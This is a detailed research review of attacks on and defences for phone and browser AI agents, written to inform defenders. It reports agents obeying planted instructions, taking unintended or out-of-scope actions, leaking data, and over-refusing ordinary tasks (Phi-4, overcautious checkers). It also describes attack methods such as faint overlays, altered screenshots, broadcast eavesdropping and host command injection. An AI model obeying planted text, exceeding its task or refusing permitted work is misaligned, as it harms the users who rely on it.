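An agent that sees both the tree and a screenshot could in principle notice that a sentence appears in only one of them. In the trials of Mobilerun, adding screenshots had mixed effects on the overall success of attacks:

- **Gemma, direct mode:** success rose from 85% to 90%.
- **Gemma, reasoning mode:** success fell from 89% to 62%.
- **Qwen, direct mode:** success fell from 55% to 43%.
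- **Qwen, reasoning mode:** success fell from 58% to 51%.

The large fall for Gemma in reasoning mode came entirely from attacks that planted visible text in notifications, overlays, calendar events and contacts. The browser overlay, for example, succeeded in all five trials without screenshots and in none of the five with them, although it still influenced the agent in four of the trials with screenshots. Hidden text succeeded in four of five trials without screenshots and in all five with them.

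Across both modes, Gemma completed the hidden instruction in nine of ten trials without screenshots and all ten with them. Qwen did so in seven of ten without screenshots and six of ten with them. Adding screenshots did not make either model much less likely to follow text that was missing from the screen. Separate software that explicitly compares the text with the screenshot might work better, but Deivasigamani and colleagues did not test this.

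Each cell of the experiment had only five trials, too few to support precise rates. An attack that works 45% of the time would still fail in all five about one time in 20, so the zeros for Mobile-Use with Qwen do not show that it is safe from those attacks. The researchers also warn that something left over from one trial, such as an open settings page, may have made the next attack easier. They used only Samsung Galaxy phones and did not test any of the leading commercial AI models.

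### Planted text on the web

Browser agents that read a web page's accessibility tree can have the same weakness. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used an automated search to find text that would trigger a chosen action, such as clicking an advertisement. On each of five websites, the text worked for at least 83% of 200 different user requests. The agent also gave away a username or password on six of 11 copied login pages that the search had not used.

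The researchers had tuned the text to one model, and it failed on two other small models. High success against a model the attacker can study in detail is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on other agents. Johnson and colleagues recommend cleaning up web content before it reaches the model and strengthening the agent's own instructions, but they tested neither.

Planted instructions are already on public websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses that a public archive had collected in October 2025. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This is a minimum because they searched only for known kinds of English phrases.

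With two further sources, they found 15,387 instructions, about 87% of them invisible to people. Many would never reach an agent that reads only the accessibility tree, because they were in places such as code comments or the technical data a server sends before a page. Most did not try to steal anything. About 4,000 aimed to protect a site's content from automated reuse, about 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation.

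Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of cases when given the page as plain text, but in only 1.1% when given a structured snapshot. The researchers think the structure helps a model recognise that text is hidden or out of place. An accessibility tree may therefore be safer than plain text, even though it can contain hidden instructions.

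The rates are far lower than on phones, but the tests are hard to compare. The text on the public pages was mostly crude and repetitive, and nobody had tailored it to the task. The models also only wrote summaries, so the test does not show what an agent with access to someone's accounts would do. In six cases, a model warned that the page contained a planted instruction and followed it anyway.

### Results for commercial models

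Commercial models have become much more resistant to attack. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on mock websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. Both models received the accessibility tree and screenshots. Saban wrote the attacks by hand, based on descriptions in earlier research, and put some of them in hidden text. None of the 140 attempts succeeded, which suggests that attacks of this kind succeed at most about 2.6% of the time.

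Saban gives two reasons not to treat this as proof of safety. First, attackers can use automated searches to find wording that people would not think of. A small search of this kind also failed, but it had only five tries per case. Second, the resistance did not extend to the same models when they acted as coding agents. Instructions planted in files that teach an agent new skills succeeded in up to 100% of trials with Claude and 79% with GPT-5.4. Model makers may have trained heavily against attacks on web pages and less against attacks elsewhere. It would be risky to assume that a model that resists planted text in a browser will also resist it in a phone's calendar.

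*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

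In July 2026, Anthropic published results for browser agents that encountered planted instructions in screenshots or page text. Without additional safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then turned on two safeguards outside the model, one that looks for planted instructions in what the agent is about to read and one that blocks dangerous actions. With both on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covers.

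Anthropic ran a separate comparison that also covered coding and other tools. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found more successful attacks through tools and outside content than through direct chat. In December 2025, OpenAI described prompt injection as an open challenge for the agent in its Atlas browser.

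None of these tests used Android's accessibility tree, so they do not show how well a phone agent with a leading model would resist such attacks, though it would probably do much better than Gemma did. Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker can plant text once and reach every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read a page with an attack that works 0.5% of the time, about 50 will follow it.

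### Comparing the tree with the screen

Deivasigamani and colleagues propose several defences but did not test them. One is to compare the accessibility tree with the screenshot and flag any text that appears only in the tree. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser prototype with a similar defence. It checks how the browser displays each piece of text for signs that the page is hiding it, but covers only some of the common ways to hide text.

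This comparison would have caught only one of the nine kinds of attack on phones, because the others used visible text or the app guide. It could also wrongly flag image descriptions and text further down a page. Removing everything it flags would make the agent worse at using apps that have good accessibility labels.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a check that compares the page's structure with the screenshot. They found that an attacker who controls an advertisement can influence both, and so can make them agree. The comparison is still worth making because it removes an easy way to hide an instruction from the user, but an agent needs other protection against instructions in visible text.

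### Checking actions against the task

A second proposal is to check each action against the user's request before the agent carries it out. If the user asks for a summary of a grocery list, opening the phone's settings should trigger a policy check or a request for confirmation. This would probably have stopped most of the attacks in the phone experiment, because eight of the nine sent the agent to the settings.

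Attacks within the app would be harder to catch. An agent that orders a pizza has to enter a delivery address, so a check that looks only at the type of action would allow a planted address. To catch it, the check has to know which address the user wanted. Many checks rely on another language model, which an attacker may also be able to mislead. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 defence set-ups for web agents, including checks of this kind, and found that attacks adapted to each defence succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

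### Recording where text came from

The agent could also record which app and part of the screen each piece of text came from, and whether the user could see it. Text from a web page or notification would then remain untrusted when the agent copies it into its plans or memory. Recording only the app's name is not enough, because a delivery app may show a restaurant's menu next to a stranger's review.

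A label does not stop a model from following the text, so something outside the model has to enforce it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this for agents that use software tools. For a pizza order, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the customer's request, but not the restaurant's page, and writes the steps.
2. A second model reads the page and extracts values such as the price. It cannot add steps to the plan.
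3. An ordinary program stores each value with a tag that records its source and who may use it.
4. Before each action, the program checks the tags against a set of rules. A rule could require the delivery address to come from the customer.

Planted text can still change a value that the second model extracts, but it cannot give the planning model new instructions. The rules limit the harm a false value can do.

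This is much harder for an agent that operates a screen, because it normally decides each step after seeing the result of the last. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with alternatives for events such as a cookie banner appearing. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for agents that use software tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, leading models planning this way kept at most 57% of their normal performance, though some smaller models improved.

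The rules are also hard to apply to clicks. A program can check a command to send an email because the command includes the recipient. A click specifies only a position on the screen, and the same click could close a banner or approve a payment. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the rules out of their design. Their design stopped planted text from adding steps to the plan, but a fake cookie banner could still lead the agent to click an advertisement, because closing banners was already in the plan.

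## Interference between the agent, the phone and the host computer

The fourth assumption was that nothing else interferes with the connection. If another app on the phone is malicious, Android's sandbox keeps it out of the delivery app. The agent, however, moves information out of the delivery app and through places that several apps can reach.

### Where another app can interfere

When an agent on a host computer orders a pizza through ADB, another app on the phone can affect the order at four points:

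1. The delivery app shows its menu, and the agent takes a screenshot. Another app can draw over the menu first, if the user has let it display over other apps.
2. Many agents save the screenshot as a file on the phone and then copy it to the computer. An app with broad access to shared storage can change the file before the agent copies it.
3. The model reads the screenshot and replies, for example, that the agent should type the customer's name. The agent puts this text into a command on the host computer. If it does so carelessly, the computer may treat part of the text as a command.
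4. The text travels to the phone and appears in the delivery app. Some agents deliver it in a broadcast, a message that Android passes to every app registered to receive it. An accessibility service can also read the text once it is in the field.

Most of this is harmless when a person uses the phone, because people aren't affected by text too faint for them to see and don't save a screenshot before each decision.

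### Seven attacks on five agents

Zhang and colleagues tested five open-source agents of this kind: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They built seven attacks into one Android app and ran each 20 times per agent. The test phones were a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15. Neither phone was rooted, so the malicious app never had full control of the system.

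Every agent was exposed to at least six of the seven attacks, and Mobile-Agent-v3 was exposed to all of them.

| Weakness | Agents affected | General remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading screen content (three attacks) | 5 of 5 | Clean up the image, and check which app is open before acting |
| Altered screenshots | 4 of 5 | Send the image straight to the computer without saving it on the phone |
| Overheard text, through broadcasts | 3 of 5 | Deliver the text only to the app that needs it |
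| Overheard text, through an accessibility service | 5 of 5 | Limit which services can read sensitive fields |
| Unsafe command handling | 4 of 5 | Keep text separate from commands |

The three attacks with misleading content exploited the agents' reliance on screenshots. In one, the app displayed text too faint for people to notice. In another, it put text in parts of the screenshot that the phone's rounded corners hide. In the third, it covered WeChat with a fake login page, and all five agents entered the user's login details there in all 20 trials. A person might wonder why WeChat was suddenly asking for a password, but the agents were following instructions to log in.

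Raising the contrast of each screenshot can expose faint text or wash it out, although Zhang and colleagues expect this method to miss some attacks. An agent can also ignore the corners of the screenshot, which the researchers consider a workaround because the mismatch between the screenshot and the visible screen comes from the hardware. To catch a fake login page, an agent can check whether the app in front is the one it meant to use, but this would probably miss text that another app draws over the correct app. Android gives third-party agents no trusted sign that a screen is genuine, so a full solution would have to come from Google.

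Attacks that altered screenshots succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 trials against each of the four agents that saved screenshots on the phone. These agents relied on the file staying the same until they collected it. An agent can defend against this by not using a file, or by taking several screenshots in quick succession and checking that they match.

The broadcast attack worked in all 20 trials against Open-AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA, and the malicious app needed no permission for it. The agents' broadcasts were meant for one app, but other apps could listen for them too. Android already lets developers restrict a broadcast to apps signed with the same key, or address it to one named app, so this weakness should be fairly easy to fix.

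Accessibility services are harder to deal with. The attack captured the text in every trial with every agent, however the agent typed it. For this attack, the paper recommends separating memory and deleting temporary files, but that doesn't address the cause, because Android itself reports text changes to accessibility services. The accessibilityDataSensitive setting addresses the cause better, because it can hide the field itself.

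Zhang and colleagues write that accessibility services can read even passwords in this way, which conflicts with the earlier finding that Android withholds the text of password fields. Their experiment does not resolve the conflict, because the agent was typing a name into a calendar event, not a password.

Unsafe command handling had the most serious consequences. If an agent copies words from the phone's screen into a command without marking them as plain text, the host computer may run part of them, so an attacker who controls those words could control the computer. In the tests, this attack opened the Windows calculator in all 20 trials against four agents. A real attacker could run a more harmful program, and the computer may hold work files, passwords and connections to other phones. Zhang and colleagues consider the flaw entirely preventable. To prevent it, the agent has to pass the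 text to the computer as a separate item that the computer does not interpret.

### How design choices protected some agents

MobA was the only agent that resisted altered screenshots. It sends each image directly to the computer and never stores it on the phone, so there is no file for another app to change. Zhang and colleagues call MobA immune in their text but list the attack as having "reduced feasibility" in their results table. They report no successful trial of the attack on MobA. Sending the image directly does not protect against a fake login page, which is already on the screen when MobA captures it.

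Open-AutoGLM was the only agent that resisted the attack on the host computer. It encodes its text before sending it, which replaces characters the computer might have mistaken for part of a command. The published code also passes the text as a separate item, the remedy the researchers recommend to everyone. Encoding may therefore be only part of the reason the attack failed, and a developer who copied the encoding alone would be relying on the weaker protection.

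Open-AutoGLM encoded all its text and sent it by broadcast. Any app that received the broadcast could decode it, so another app could read everything the agent typed. Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA used broadcasts only for characters that ADB's typing function could not handle, such as Chinese ones. The researchers deliberately included such characters in the test, so the result does not show that these two agents expose everything they type.

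AppAgent and AppAgentX avoided broadcasts by always using ADB's typing function, but they put the text into the command unsafely, which exposed the host computer. Each of the five agents therefore had at least one weakness in how it sent text. A developer could avoid these weaknesses by using ADB's typing function where it works, passing the text separately from the command, and addressing any broadcast to a single app.

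### Reading an instruction and obeying it

Some of the attack results show that the model could recognise planted content, but not that it would follow planted instructions. In the faint-text test, Zhang and colleagues displayed a neutral sentence containing no instruction and checked whether the model could read it. The tests of hidden corners and altered screenshots also counted an attack as successful if the model recognised the planted content.

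Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. The researchers took the point at which people stop seeing such text from earlier work on human vision, and they do not report a test with people.

An agent is much less certain to follow the text than to read it. Wu and colleagues put visible instructions on the screen, such as one to cancel the task, and recorded what five open-source agents did, all of them using GPT-4o. DroidBot-GPT followed the instructions in two of ten trials, AppAgent in six and Mobile-Agent-v2 in all ten. GPT-4o read the faint text every time, so AppAgent would probably read a hidden instruction more often than it followed one.

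In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu and colleagues (2025) also measured agents' behaviour, by changing content that outsiders can control, such as posts and messages, without using a malicious app. In one example, a user asked an agent to delete some recipes. The agent read a false message about a fault in the recipe app and considered clearing all the app's data. Across seven agents, misleading content written by people worked in 28.8% of cases on average.

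Newer commercial models resisted planted instructions better in the tests described in the previous section. Faint text still gives an attacker an advantage, because a user watching the phone cannot notice it.

Tests of the other four attacks measured real effects: the agent entered login details in the fake page, the malicious app received the text, or the calculator opened. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated a complete attack on AppAgent, in which an app on the phone caused a command to run on the computer, but gave no success rate.

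Two of the agents did not run on the models their developers chose. AppAgent used GPT-4o because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4V. Mobile-Agent-v3's own model, GUI-Owl, was not available as an online service, so the researchers used Qwen3-VL after the project confirmed that they could. These substitutions matter for results that depend on how a model interprets the screen or selects an action, but they make little difference to eavesdropping on text, because the agent broadcasts the text whichever model generated it.

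With 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as low as about 86%. The researchers present their results as evidence that the attacks are possible, not as an estimate of how often they would succeed on people's phones.

### What an attacker needs first

All seven attacks start with a malicious app already on the phone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who install apps only from carefully checked stores face less risk. They suggest that a picture sent through a messaging app could carry hidden text without any malicious app, but they report no test of this.

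Most of the attacks also need a permission. Displaying faint text or text in the corners requires permission to draw over other apps, which *MobileProbe* excludes from its own attacks because Android does not grant it by default. The fake login page and one of the two ways of capturing text need an accessibility service. On recent versions of Android, altering screenshots requires permission to manage all files. Only the broadcast attack needed no permission, and it only captures text, although the paper's abstract describes agents being hijacked by an app without privileged permissions.

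A user might grant one of these permissions to a screen dimmer or a file manager without realizing that it could affect the agent. It is worth checking which apps have these permissions before using an ADB-based agent on a personal phone.

Zhang and colleagues had difficulty reporting the flaws. They contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but the companies' security programmes did not clearly cover these open-source projects, and the projects' GitHub pages had no private channel for security reports. The researchers therefore used public contacts and outside reporting services, and allowed 90 days before publication where they could. They promise to add any fixes to later versions of the paper but list none so far. Anyone running these agents would need to check the current code to know whether the flaws are fixed.

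### Whether built-in agents are safer

Built-in agents can avoid some of these weak points. *ActReal (2026)*, a paper on how apps detect automation, explains that a privileged agent can capture the screen and send touches through private system functions. It does not need a debugging connection or a screenshot in shared storage.

The best comparison is by Wu and colleagues, who built AgentScan. This partly automated tool installs test apps on a phone, gives the agent ordinary tasks and records how the agent responds to attacks. They identified 11 attack surfaces, or parts of an agent's work that an attacker could exploit. Two involve the words a user gives the model, six the screen, and three the way the agent uses Android.

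The researchers applied AgentScan to five open-source agents (AutoDroid, Mobile-Agent, Mobile-Agent-v2, AppAgent and DroidBot-GPT) and four commercial ones, which the paper calls Agent-A to Agent-D. On average, an agent was vulnerable on 6.3 of the 11 surfaces. AppAgent was vulnerable on eight and the other open-source agents on seven each. Agent-A was vulnerable on four, Agent-B and Agent-C on five each, and Agent-D on seven across its two modes.

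Wu and colleagues do not make it entirely clear which of the four commercial products were built in. They first describe them as a mix of built-in and third-party agents, but later discuss all four as system-level agents. Agent-A and Agent-B are probably built in, because they can simulate touches inside the operating system. If so, built-in agents did better than the open-source ones, but still had several weaknesses.

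None of the four commercial products carried out the malicious requests the researchers typed, such as one to delete every photo. Only Agent-D followed instructions planted on the screen. Wu and colleagues attribute this resistance to fixed workflows, in which a developer writes the steps in advance and the model mainly interprets the request. Planted text has little influence when the model does not choose the agent's next step.

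Fixed workflows also made these agents easier to disrupt. When another app changed the structure of the screen, Agent-A, Agent-B and Agent-C failed in all ten trials because they could not find the buttons they expected. Mobile-Agent and Mobile-Agent-v2 were unaffected, since they worked only from screenshots.

Agent-D had one mode that relied on images and another that relied on the accessibility tree. In image mode, fake buttons fooled it in five of ten trials, planted text in eight, and changes to the tree in two. In tree mode, changes to the tree fooled it in nine trials, while fake buttons and planted text never did. An agent that uses both inputs therefore needs to compare them, or it may have the weaknesses of both.

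Two attacks affected only the commercial products, all four of them. These products open other apps through Android's own functions instead of tapping an icon. In one test, the researchers replaced a real app with an impostor that had the same internal name, and the products opened the impostor. A criminal would have to persuade a user to make that replacement. In the other test, a malicious app intercepted links that open a particular page in another app. A link to a navigation app could reveal the user's home and work addresses. An agent can reduce both risks by checking the receiving app's signature, which identifies its developer.

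Three of the four commercial products also wrote sensitive information, including users' instructions, to Android's system log. Developers can prevent this by removing such details from the log. Two device makers acknowledged the findings, but the paper does not report that either had released a fix.

The open-source agents all used GPT-4o, while the commercial products presumably used models that their makers had chosen. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the models rather than from the products being built in.

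### Checking the screen before acting

Better design can stop many of these attacks without a new model. Wu and colleagues changed Mobile-Agent-v2 so that it matched each action to an element in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. They also made it compare text on the screen more strictly with the user's request, and check the screen again just before acting. They then repeated the attacks:

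| Attack | Successes before, of 10 | Successes after, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request from the user | 5 | 1 |
| Unusual characters that confuse the model | 2 | 0 |
| Fake button or field | 9 | 2 |
| Fake app icon | 10 | 0 |
| Instruction planted on the screen | 10 | 2 |
| Invisible layer that intercepts taps | 10 | 0 |
| Pop-up that appears just before a tap | 10 | 0 |

The last two attacks had been among the most effective, succeeding against seven of the nine agents. According to the paper's introduction, both worked on every agent, but its results table does not support this. An agent that checks the screen again before it taps can notice a new pop-up.

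These results are promising, but the researchers did not adapt their attacks to the new defences, as a determined attacker would. They also do not report whether the changes made Mobile-Agent-v2 slower or worse at ordinary tasks.

### When a deceived model decides whether to ask

Zhang and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm sensitive actions, but warn that this is not enough if the model decides which actions are sensitive.

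Suppose a customer tells an agent to ask before paying for a pizza, but a malicious app makes the payment button look like one that closes an advertisement. The agent doesn't recognize the tap as a payment, so it taps the button without asking and the order goes through. A stricter instruction to ask before every payment would not have helped, because the agent was already following the customer's rule as far as it could tell.

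Google's sample ADB agent would have this weakness even if a developer added a proper confirmation prompt, because the prompt would appear only when the model triggered it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the decision to require approval should depend on what the action does, not on the model's view of the screen. For example, an ordinary program outside the model could require approval whenever the agent types a password or opens a banking app. Taps are harder to judge. The program could look up the button at the tapped position in the accessibility tree, but another app may have altered the tree as well as the screen. It would be safer to ask the user whenever the tree and the screenshot don't match.

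If the deceived model writes the confirmation question, the user may see a request to close an advertisement and approve it. A useful question would show the price and delivery address, taken from a source that the malicious app cannot change.

The prompt should also appear somewhere the agent cannot reach, because an agent that uses ADB might otherwise approve it itself. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking through a separate channel. For an agent that runs on a host computer, this could be a window on that computer that the agent cannot click.

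Android has a newer framework for screen automation. According to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, the system shows a permission dialog when an assistant asks to automate other apps, so a deceived model cannot skip it. The dialog covers whole apps, up to six in a session, rather than individual actions. The user can take over at any time, but otherwise the assistant decides when to hand over control for a purchase. A deceived assistant could still pay for the wrong order in a delivery app unless the app required something only the customer could provide, such as a fingerprint.

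## Mistakes and overreach when nobody is watching

The owner of a phone agent may be asleep while it works, which breaks the fifth assumption, that a person is watching. The agent can then do harm by misunderstanding an ordinary request or doing more than its user wanted, even without a malicious app or planted instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

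### One approval for many actions

A user pairs a computer, turns on an accessibility service or clicks "Allow" in Chrome before the agent starts work, and the agent then chooses its own steps. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) tested an agent that took about eight steps per task. At five tasks a day, it would take about 1,200 steps a month. A single ADB pairing could cover all of them, including steps in apps the user installed later.

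A permission also doesn't record what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task. It notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a user refuses a request. That helps if the user objected to one method, but not if they objected to the action itself.

Asking the user at every step would mean about 40 questions a day for the same agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older research in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and many accepted consent dialogs because they looked familiar. With agents, the action may also not contain the information the user needs to judge it. For example, a request to tap "Send" does not show whether the agent has chosen the right message.

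The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. The reports don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

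*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways for agents to ask users for permission less often. An "always allow" option reduces prompts but silently widens what the agent may do. Approving a plan in advance also reduces them, but a plan to "forward the login code" looks correct even if the agent later picks the wrong code. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents' only alternative to asking the user was often a second model that reviews the agent's actions, and that users may have little or no control over that model.

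### What MobileSafetyBench tests

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) measured whether phone agents notice risks in the tasks people give them. The benchmark runs on Android emulators and has 250 tasks in 13 apps, including messaging, banking and stock trading apps. Fifty tasks contain planted instructions. The other 200 are everyday scenarios, which the researchers divided equally into low-risk and high-risk tasks with the help of a survey.

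Some tasks repeat the same request on phones that are set up differently. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share a picture by Bluetooth, but one phone holds a harmless picture and the other a picture of credit card details. A good agent would share the first and hesitate over the second.

The benchmark reports a goal achievement rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes as instructed, and a refusal rate, which is the share in which it refuses or asks for the user's consent. An agent should have a high goal achievement rate on low-risk tasks and a high refusal rate on high-risk ones. Automatic rules check the agent's actions and their effects on settings, files and app databases.

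Counting a request for consent as a refusal is reasonable, because the agent has not yet done any harm. But the score does not measure what happens if the user approves out of habit.

The first version, *MobileSafetyBench* (2024), appeared in October 2024, and most of the models tested date from around then:

| Model | Completed low-risk tasks | Refused or asked in high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|
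| GPT-4o | 82% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 67% |

GPT-4o completed 60% of the high-risk tasks. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, refused 73% of the low-risk tasks, so its refusals of high-risk tasks are weak evidence of caution. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, had the best balance, but no model refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks.

The researchers had already prompted these models to list safety considerations before planning each action. In a separate test, this prompt raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on high-risk tasks from 6% to 36% and barely affected its performance on low-risk ones.

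The models could often recognize the danger. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the risky content by itself and asked about it, the model detected the risk in 92% of tasks, but it handled the risk in only 36% when acting as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 92% to 66%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well in both settings. A separate model that only checks actions might therefore catch risks that the agent overlooks while trying to finish a task.

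### Results for newer models

Lee, Jin and Lee tested their agent, which used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 of the benchmark's everyday tasks. It succeeded in about 76%, meaning it acted safely in a high-risk task or completed a low-risk one. Averaging the two rates in the table above gives about 57% for GPT-4o and 69% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests progress, but the comparison is rough because the newer test used fewer tasks and may have used a different mix.

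*PhoneHarness* (2026) tested agents that use one model to direct the work and another to operate the screen. The agents refused between 80% and 90% of dangerous actions. With DeepSeek V4 directing, the rate was 80% with one screen model and 86.7% with another, so a developer who replaces only the screen model should repeat the safety tests.

An agent can order the right pizza and still give away data that the order did not require, so privacy has to be tested separately. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five models on 300 harmless tasks in ten imitation apps. The apps recorded everything the agents typed, even in forms they never submitted. The researchers checked whether each agent asked for personal data it did not need, entered contact details in unnecessary promotional boxes, or filled in optional personal fields.

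They averaged these checks into a privacy score from 0 to 1 and counted how often an agent both finished the task and scored at least 0.7:

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with a privacy score of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% |

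Claude completed the most tasks, but about 43% of those fell below the privacy threshold. Every model's most persistent problem was filling in optional fields. The food delivery app had the most tempting promotional boxes, and the models' average score for avoiding them was only 40%.

A simulated user granted every request for data, so the test measured the agents' own restraint. A real user tired of consent requests might also grant them all. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, but Claude's result suggests that being better at finishing tasks will not by itself make an agent more careful with data.

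### Three ways to mishandle a login code

Suppose a woman shares a streaming account with her brother and asks her agent to forward him the message with the service's login code. Her inbox also contains a login code from her bank.

The agent might misread the task and choose the bank's message because it is newer. It could then easily report success, because it would be using the right app and sending a login code to the right person. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such misbehaviour on harmless tasks from deliberate misuse and prompt injection, and adds that small screens and crowded buttons make wrong taps more likely on phones. The agents in MobileSafetyBench also sometimes mishandled login codes.

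The agent might instead choose the right message but first open the bank's messages, which it did not need. If its model runs on a remote server, the bank code may leave the phone even though the brother never receives it. A confirmation before sending the message would come too late to prevent this. Whether the agent needs a piece of data depends on the task, so *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark, supplies the task and the agent's feedback with each screenshot.

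The agent can correct a wrong message or recipient until it sends the message. After that, deleting the message from the woman's phone may leave a copy on her brother's.

A rule against ever forwarding login codes would prevent the worst result but also block what she asked for. The agent has to check that her request covers this particular code and recipient.

### Checking each action before it happens

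*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) proposes a small model that runs on the phone and checks each action before the agent carries it out. It keeps a record of what the user has authorised, because the evidence may come from a screen the agent saw much earlier.

In one example, a user authorises a money transfer, and the agent finds the recipient's number in WhatsApp at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6. It taps "Send" at step 8 and "Confirm" at step 9, which completes the transfer. The checker may block the agent from step 6, when its actions stop matching the request, and must do so by step 9. "Send" is ambiguous because it completes the action in some apps and only opens a confirmation page in others.

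Earlier checkers often treat preparation as dangerous. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the result of each action and judge whether the action is safe. One of their training examples labels tapping the checkout button as unsafe, although the user had asked to buy a T-shirt. Zhang, Li and Chen argue that labels like this teach a checker to reject ordinary tasks.

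The 2-billion-parameter model caught 76.2% of violations, up from 64.5% before training. It intervened too early in 5.2% of cases, down from 58.6%. The violations came from simulated attacks, so the model may do better or worse on honest mistakes. Each check takes about 4.7 seconds on a recent phone chip, which would add nearly 40 seconds to an eight-step task.

*CORA* lets the user choose how much risk to accept. A model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1, and the agent proceeds without intervention only if the score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use *n* actions that they have already labelled as harmful or harmless. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

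(harmful actions at or below the threshold + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the user's risk limit

With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, at most nine harmful actions may fall at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds only on average, and only if the agent's future actions resemble the labelled ones. For an agent that takes eight steps per task, a limit of 1% per action would allow up to one harmful action in about every 12 tasks.

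### Which protections the older interfaces enforce

ADB, accessibility services and CDP leave most supervision to the agent's own code:

| Protection | What the interface enforces | Effect in the login code example |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | The user can cut off access; the agent's code has to pause and ask for help | Helps only before the agent sends the message |
| Confirmation before payment | Nothing; the agent's code has to ask | None, unless it also covers sending messages |
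| List of allowed apps | No list that the user can set in ADB or Android's accessibility settings | None, because messaging is the right app |
| Activity log | No simple history of the task for the user; the agent's code has to keep one | Reveals the mistake afterwards |
| Separate test accounts | The agent cannot use logins that are absent | Keeps the bank code out of reach if it goes to another phone |

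Takeover is the easiest to enforce, because turning off debugging or the accessibility service stops an agent that depends on it, but someone has to notice the problem in time. Lee, Jin and Lee also gave their agent tools that change app data directly, which reduced the average number of steps from 8.1 to 6.5. A person watching the screen may see less of what an agent does when it uses such tools.

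Having the agent ask the user for confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it appears. A deceived model may never ask, as the previous section explained, and ADB and CDP won't stop the payment because they handle a tap on a payment button like any other tap. A confirmation required by the delivery app or bank is more reliable, as long as the agent cannot complete it for the user.

Lists of allowed apps work best when something outside the agent enforces them. A separate Windows account, the Automation permission on macOS, and Android's Computer Control can all do this.

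A log can help the user decide whether to change a password or contact the bank, though it cannot undo a sent message. The log should record what the agent did as well as how it interpreted the request. If the agent misread the request, its summary may show only that it forwarded the login code.

Separate accounts give the strongest protection because they do not depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention. But they help little when the task is to forward a message from someone's own inbox, because the agent then needs access to the private data that makes its mistakes harmful.

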